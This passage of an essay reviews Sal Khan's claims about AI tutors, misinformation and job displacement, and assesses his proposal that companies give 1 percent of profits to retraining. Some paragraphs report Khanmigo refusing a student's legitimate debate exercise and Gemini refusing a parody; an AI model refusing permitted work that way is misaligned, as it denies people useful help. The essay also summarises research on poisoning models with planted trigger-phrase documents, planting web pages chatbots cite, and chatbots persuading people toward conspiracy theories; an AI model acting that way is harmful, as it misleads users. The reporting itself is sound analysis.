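To show that AI can resist misinformation, Khan quotes a conversation in which a student asks Khanmigo to debate the shape of the Earth, with the student arguing that it is round and Khanmigo that it is flat. Khanmigo refuses, saying that the Earth's roundness is an established fact, and lists the evidence, including the Earth's round shadow on the Moon and photographs from space.

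It is an odd example to choose, because the student already held the correct view and wanted to practise defending it. That is a good exercise, and Khanmigo prevented it. Khanmigo will play Jay Gatsby, so it could surely have played a flat-earther and explained afterwards what was wrong with the arguments. Garlikov makes a similar complaint about guardrails in general, after Google's Gemini refused to write him a song parody that he believes was legal.

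Khanmigo's answer also includes the false claim that the view from a mountain or a high-rise building clearly shows the Earth's curvature. The curve is very hard to see from below the height at which airliners fly. A flat-earther who has been up a skyscraper would quickly dispute this claim, and Khan prints it without comment.

Later tests on election conspiracy theories also found right conclusions mixed with wrong details. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told Hendrix (2026) that every chatbot his team tried had disputed every such theory, even under repeated questioning. Yet one in three responses had a factual error.

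Khan also hopes that AI can bring a student who is drifting into misinformation back to "moderate viewpoints". In 2024, a few months after the book came out, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published good evidence in *Science* that chatbots can weaken false beliefs. They asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue against it. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the model's claims and found almost all of them true.

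Later research suggests that this persuasive power depends less on the truth than it first seemed. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive about politics also tended to make them less accurate. Costello and colleagues have since reported that a model told to promote conspiracy theories can raise belief in them about as effectively as one told to debunk them can lower it. Khan's hope is therefore reasonable for a tutor whose makers want it to correct falsehoods, but a chatbot whose makers want it to spread them could be just as effective.

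Moderate viewpoints are not always right. Garlikov thinks Khan confuses bias with judgment. Khan praises an AI tutor that responds to a student's question about why America has a Second Amendment by asking why the Founders included it. Garlikov would prefer a tutor who challenges bad arguments on either side of the gun debate, since you can show that someone's evidence is weak without taking the opposite side.

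### Can an individual influence a large model?

Khan writes that individuals would find it fairly difficult to influence a large language model dramatically. This seemed reasonable in 2024, when people assumed that a few bad pages would have little effect among the billions used in training. Research since 2025 has shown that a few hundred planted documents can make a model malfunction whenever its input contains a particular phrase. In those tests, larger models needed hardly more planted documents than smaller ones.

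The researchers mostly taught models to do something harmless, such as producing gibberish, and their models were much smaller than the leading ones. Making a model lie about vaccines to everyone who asks is harder, so Khan may still be right about that. But someone can get a false claim into an answer without changing the training data. Putting up a web page that the chatbot finds and cites can be enough, as the voter guides showed.

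People inside the company can change a chatbot's answers even more easily, by editing its standing instructions. In May 2025, Grok's replies to unrelated questions began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

### Which humans, and how many users

Garlikov largely agrees with the comparative standard. He thinks what matters about AI is whether it is right more often than people are, and he points out that teachers and textbooks make mistakes too. But he also recognises that a better average can hide worse failures. He leaves open whether it would be reasonable to use self-driving cars that had a quarter as many fatal accidents as human drivers if some of those accidents consisted of driving off a cliff for no reason. Counting a chatbot's errors similarly misses the difference between misspelling a candidate's name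 and giving the wrong polling day.

A low baseline can also excuse a poor tool, since almost any chatbot looks good compared with cable news or a conspiracy forum. A school deciding whether to use one should compare it with the teachers and library it already has. An employer with biased recruiters can remove names from applications and ask every candidate the same interview questions without buying AI. Khan would probably accept such improvements, since he says the choice is not between AI and humans, but in his chapter he mostly compares AI with human institutions at their worst.

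Scale is the other difficulty. A teacher who misremembers a date misleads one class, while a popular model can give the same wrong date to millions. Jamal can get around one prejudiced recruiter by applying elsewhere, but that won't help if every employer in town uses the same biased software. Garlikov thinks scale is the main difference between human and AI failings.

Khan could reply that scale also makes errors easier to correct. Once OpenAI notices an error, it can correct it for everybody, whereas Garlikov mentions that the economist John Kenneth Galbraith taught a mistake for years before he spotted it. But that reply depends on someone noticing the error. Students who all get a date from the same model may never have a reason to check it, though they would if two teachers disagreed about it.

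## Job displacement and the 1 percent retraining proposal

An AI that passes Khan's comparative standard does a job better than the people who do it now, so those people may lose their jobs. In *Brave New Words*, he expected the effect on employment to be "a mixed bag". Copywriters who use AI might become three to five times as productive, so companies would need far fewer of them. Those who relied most on AI would keep their jobs, and "the other 90 percent" would have to find something else to do. He expected software engineers to do much better, because AI would make many new products possible and so increase demand for engineers.

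In the early 2000s, when American companies were sending software work to India, Khan was a young engineer who feared that cheap foreign labour would ruin his career. He went to business school and moved into finance. Then the internet and smartphones created far more work for programmers, and their salaries rose much faster than inflation.

Khan sees this as a reason for optimism about engineers, but it also shows how hard it is to pick a safe career. He made a similar guess in the book when he suggested that a creative copywriter could become a prompt engineer, which was then one of "the hottest jobs". By spring 2025, The Wall Street Journal was calling that job obsolete.

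Khan was more pessimistic about whole companies. A small, automated firm can undercut a larger one that depends on human labour and take its customers, and he thought this would lead to a net loss of jobs. His example was Chegg, a homework-help company whose shares fell by almost half in May 2023 after it admitted that students were using ChatGPT instead. The net loss is clear enough within one industry, but across the economy, customers who pay less for one thing can spend more on another. That may create jobs elsewhere, though not necessarily for the people who lost theirs. Khan's advice in 2024 was to adapt rather than resist.

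### A darker forecast

Khan still sounded fairly cheerful before a November 2025 webinar for parents. In ParentMap's *How to Help Your Child Thrive in an AI-Driven World*, he called this "a scary but exciting moment" and said that good AI skills might get a child a job, even with the New York Yankees.

His New York Times essay, published on 27 December, was much more pessimistic. Khan described passing three driverless Waymo taxis on his way to meet a venture capitalist friend in Silicon Valley. The friend told him that a huge call centre in the Philippines, in which his firm had invested, had just deployed AI agents capable of replacing 80 percent of its staff. Khan thought the same could happen across the Philippine industry within a few years. He also expected driverless cars to displace ride-share drivers as quickly as Uber and Lyft had shrunk the taxi trade, with delivery and long-haul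 trucking to follow. He now listed software engineering among the jobs that would need much less human labour. Little more than a year and a half earlier, he had predicted endless work for engineers who used AI creatively.

Khan went further in February 2026, saying that if white-collar work shrank by even 10 percent, "it's going to feel like a depression" (Angelo, 2026, *The godfather of AI predicts mass unemployment is on its way*). About 100 million Americans work in management, professional, sales and office jobs. If a tenth of those jobs disappeared and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise from 4.3 percent that month to around 10 percent, which matches the peak after the 2008 financial crisis but is less than half the rate of the early 1930s.

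Khan also considered what workers would lose besides pay. He told Angelo that many of these workers had earned high salaries for 20 years and that "their identity is tied to this." When Knowledge at Wharton raised the same problem, he said that many well-paid people with fancy titles already feel little meaning or purpose, and that it's even harder to feel needed if you can't put food on the table.

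Economists have not found displacement on this scale so far. In July 2026, Lichtenberg reported that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, saw no significant impact on the American labour market (*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, 2026). A month later the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson said there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), although he thought AI would probably affect entry-level jobs.

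This doesn't refute Khan, who was talking about the next few years. He told Angelo that if the trouble arrives in three years, it will be too late to start building a response. The think tank Equitable Growth similarly argued in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* (November 2026) that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for inaction. That's reasonable, because a training system takes years to build and would be useful even if Khan is wrong about AI.

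### What has happened to call centres

Khan's main example is second-hand, and he names neither the friend nor the call centre. He also moves quickly from software that *could* replace 80 percent of the staff to jobs that "were disappearing overnight". An employer with the software can still keep many of its staff because customers dislike the software, it fails on difficult calls or business is growing.

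The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call-centre employment was 5.3 percent below its peak of December 2023. The decline, which began in rich countries, ended more than a decade of growth and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the Philippines, however, the industry association told The Straits Times that its members had added about 60,000 workers in 2025, growth of roughly 3 percent in an industry of about 1.8 million.

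The association has an incentive to make the industry look healthy, and its figure includes other outsourced work, such as accounting, so call-centre jobs could be falling while the total rises. Even so, the collapse that Khan feared had not begun there by the end of 2025. Revelio's figures suggest a slow decline, perhaps because companies are not replacing everyone who leaves.

Revelio also found that, in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. AI might take over those jobs too. This supports Khan's view that people need better routes into different occupations, even if he was wrong about the speed.

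### How the 1 percent fund would work

The venture capitalist was uncomfortable enough about the call centre to commit 1 percent of his firm's profits to helping people learn new skills. Khan wants every company that benefits from automation to do the same, which he thinks includes most American companies. SmarterX's *CEO Proposes 1% Tax on Companies that Profit from AI* calls the idea a tax, but in the essay Khan asks companies to give the money and presents giving as a way to avoid being taxed.

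According to Khan's essay, about a dozen of the world's largest corporations make more than a trillion dollars in combined profit each year, so 1 percent of their profits would provide $10 billion annually. An independent nonprofit could run the fund and work with companies to make sure the training covered the skills they needed. Part of the money would pay for a central online training platform, along with coaching, mentorship and apprenticeships.

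Suppose a delivery driver loses her job to a driverless van and wants to work in a hospital, but she never properly learned the fractions she needs to work out doses. Under Khan's plan, she would study maths online for free, at her own pace, and then take a test. A hospital would accept the result as evidence that she was ready for an apprenticeship, regardless of how many hours she had spent in class. Khan would start many of these paths in high school and keep them open throughout people's lives.

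The test is the hard part, because a shared credential would help only if employers trusted it. Khan told Angelo that companies' existing training programmes are too specific to be very useful elsewhere, and he has complained that Microsoft takes little interest in a Google certificate. Tim Knowles, president of the Carnegie Foundation, wrote in a commentary for Fortune (July 2026) that the standards and tools for assessing workforce skills "aren't yet where we need to be." His foundation created the unit of classroom hours on which American schools still base credit, an example of how long a widely accepted standard can last.

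It's unclear whether the plan would help the Filipino workers who prompted it. Angelo describes a "national reskilling collective", and the health-care openings Khan cites are in the United States, where someone who loses a call-centre job in Manila could not easily take a new job.

### What $10 billion a year would buy

Khan wants the fund to help "tens of millions of people". Split equally, $10 billion would provide $1,000 each for 10 million people, or $200 each for 50 million. Because the money would come every year, the fund could provide $2,000 each for 50 million people if they were spread evenly over a decade. Its annual budget would also be much larger than federal grants for training adults and laid-off workers, which came to little more than $2 billion in 2024.

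Even $200 may be plenty for online lessons, which are cheap to provide to one more person. But it would buy only about four hours with a coach at $50 an hour. Khan's experience with Khanmigo, which most students ignored, suggests that coaching matters.

Good training has usually cost more. The research organisation MDRC ran a randomised trial of WorkAdvance, which trained low-income adults for particular industries and helped them find jobs. The programme cost roughly $5,200 to $6,700 a person and raised earnings in the second year by about 14 percent on average. One provider, which taught information technology in New York, raised earnings by 26 percent, while another had no clear effect. At $6,000 each, Khan's fund could train about 1.7 million people a year.

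Spending money on training does not guarantee such results. In a much larger trial of the main federal programmes, published in 2017, the research firm Mathematica compared job seekers who could get money for training with others who got only counselling and job-search help. After 30 months, the offer of training money had not raised earnings. Khan's plan looks more like WorkAdvance, because he wants employers involved from the start and a job at the end.

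*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, a 2025 Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Benjamin Hyman and colleagues, provides the most relevant evidence on AI. They studied 1.6 million spells of federally funded training between 2012 and 2023, and compared the trainees' earnings with those of similar people who got only job-search help. Workers from occupations highly exposed to AI gained substantially from training, although about 25 percent less than workers from less exposed occupations. Among the highly exposed workers, those who trained for AI-intensive jobs gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training.

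This is encouraging for Khan, but the gains came mainly from the study's last years, when employers were short of staff. He is planning for a time when millions of people lose their jobs at once, and a certificate may be worth much less then. The study also ends just as companies were starting to use generative AI, so few of its trainees could have lost their jobs to the technology.

Khan's arithmetic also includes nothing for rent. An earlier study by Hyman looked at Americans who had lost their jobs to foreign trade and qualified for a programme that combined retraining with extended unemployment benefits. They earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who were turned down, although the yearly advantage had faded by the end. Without income support, a laid-off driver with children may be unable to finish even a free course. Apprenticeships would help because they pay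 wages, but the United States had fewer than 700,000 registered apprentices in 2024, so employers would have to create millions of new places.

### Would companies pay?

Khan writes that contributing "isn't charity" and gives companies two self-interested reasons to do it. If the public sees profits soar while people lose their livelihoods, a backlash will follow "through regulation, taxes or outright bans on automation." And people without jobs can't afford to buy what the companies sell. He thinks companies would barely feel a 1 percent contribution.

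But a company gets these benefits whether or not it pays. If Microsoft contributes and Amazon doesn't, any new tax will fall on both, and the retrained workers will shop at Amazon too. Khan saw this problem when he argued against a pause in AI development, saying it would slow down only the people who follow rules. Yet his retraining proposal relies on conscientious companies, which would pay while their competitors kept their money.

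Some companies might still give. American companies already donate roughly 1 percent of their pre-tax profits to charity, according to the annual Giving USA report, and Salesforce has long given away 1 percent of its equity, products and staff time. But a company might just relabel what it already gives. Companies that give can also lay people off. Angelo reports that Salesforce cut 4,000 customer service workers after adopting AI.

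The amount a company gives also depends on what the 1 percent is taken from. In the essay Khan asks for 1 percent of profits, while Angelo reports that companies could give 1 percent of either profits or personnel costs. A company that spends $1 billion a year on staff and makes $100 million in profit could replace half its staff with AI that costs $200 million a year, raising its profit to $400 million. Its contribution would rise from $1 million to $4 million if based on profits, but fall from $10 million to $5 million if based on personnel costs, just as the laid-off workers needed it. But a company that was losing money would give nothing under the profits version, however many people it had laid off.

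In The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, instead proposes taxing AI providers based on how much text their models process and how much computing power they use. The government would collect the tax even if employers laid people off before AI companies made a profit, and would charge more for use by big corporations. Casar points out that employers pay payroll tax on workers but not on the AI that replaces them, so the current system rewards automation.

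Khan would spend the money mainly on public jobs, modelled on the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s, and would adjust the rate to stop AI from raising unemployment. He also supports retraining, but thinks that during mass unemployment, retraining alone may be "like offering swimming lessons to passengers of the Titanic."

One difficulty with Casar's tax is that it would fall on an AI that helps a nurse with paperwork as well as on one that replaces her. Casar accepts that the tax may slow AI adoption and sees that as partly a benefit. Khan would presumably call Casar's proposal the backlash he warned about, since it came only five months after the essay. But if the threat of a tax is what would persuade companies to give, Khan needs people like Casar to make that threat believable.

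Khan may be closer to Casar on jobs than the essay suggests. When the host of the College Board's podcast mentioned universal basic income, Khan replied that he was "a fan of universal basic work". He did not explain what he meant, but he said reskilling might be the subject of his next book.

### Which jobs would people retrain for?

Khan responds to the fear that there will be nothing left to train for by saying that "there is no shortage of meaningful work, only a shortage of pathways into it." In the version of the essay in DT Next's *Labour displacement*, he cites nearly two million health-care openings a year in the United States, a global shortage of 44 million teachers by 2030, and a need for more than 500,000 additional construction workers a year. He also expects hospitality and elder care to grow because they depend on empathy and human presence.

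These figures are less comforting than they look. Most of the health-care openings are to replace people who retire or change occupation, and other people are already training to fill them. Sub-Saharan Africa needs about a third of the missing teachers, and many of its governments can't afford to pay them. The construction estimate changes with the economy. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade body, put it at about 500,000 for 2024 but 439,000 for 2025.

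Pay is a bigger problem. Khan told Angelo that a laid-off truck driver might become "a radiology tech or a nurse's aide". According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median heavy-truck driver earned about $57,000 in 2024, a radiologic technologist about $78,000 and a nursing assistant about $40,000. The driver could earn about $21,000 a year more as a technologist, but that job usually requires a two-year degree, and Khan says in the essay that "we don't need to send millions of people back to college." She could become a nursing assistant within weeks, but would earn about $17,000 a year less. A software developer on the median salary of $133,000 would lose much more in either job.

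If millions of people turned to care work, the competition might also hold wages down. Those jobs may not stay safe from automation either, since Khan expects robots to reduce the need for warehouse workers, and an aide's work also involves lifting and carrying. Teaching may be a better option. Khan told the College Board that it was "one of the safest jobs in an AI world" because of its human element, but someone would have to pay for the extra teachers.

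### Who has taken it up

Apart from the friend's firm, no company appears to have publicly adopted the 1 percent pledge by early December 2026, and nobody has set up the fund. Khan has begun work on training. In April 2026, Khan Academy, TED and the testing organisation ETS (2026) announced the Khan TED Institute, a mostly online college that is developing its programmes with Google, Microsoft, Accenture, Bain, McKinsey and Replit. Fore (2026), in *This CEO has teamed up with Google, Microsoft, and McKinsey*, reports that the institute expects to open within 12 to 24 months and will seek accreditation. Its first degree will be a bachelor's in applied AI, and students will advance by showing they have mastered the material.

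The institute follows Khan's essay in judging people by what they can do and asking employers what they need. But students will have to pay tuition, which Khan told Mountain View Voice (2026) he wants to keep below $10,000 in total. That is cheap for an American degree but a lot for somebody who has just lost a job at a call centre. The essay called for free routes into work, including the trades and health care, and a paid degree in applied AI is quite different. The degree also prepares students for AI-intensive jobs. Hyman and colleagues found smaller gains from training aimed at such jobs, although they studied federal training programmes, not degrees.

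Khan has promised staff at Khan Academy that anyone who builds AI that can automate their own role will be promoted, not replaced, according to Bain's *Sal Khan, Khan Academy* (2026), the page for an August podcast. The promise gives them a good reason to share what they know about automating their work instead of hiding it to protect their jobs. An organisation can keep such a promise while it has enough new work for everyone, but this would be much harder at the companies whose leaders tell Khan in private that they could manage with a quarter of the team.
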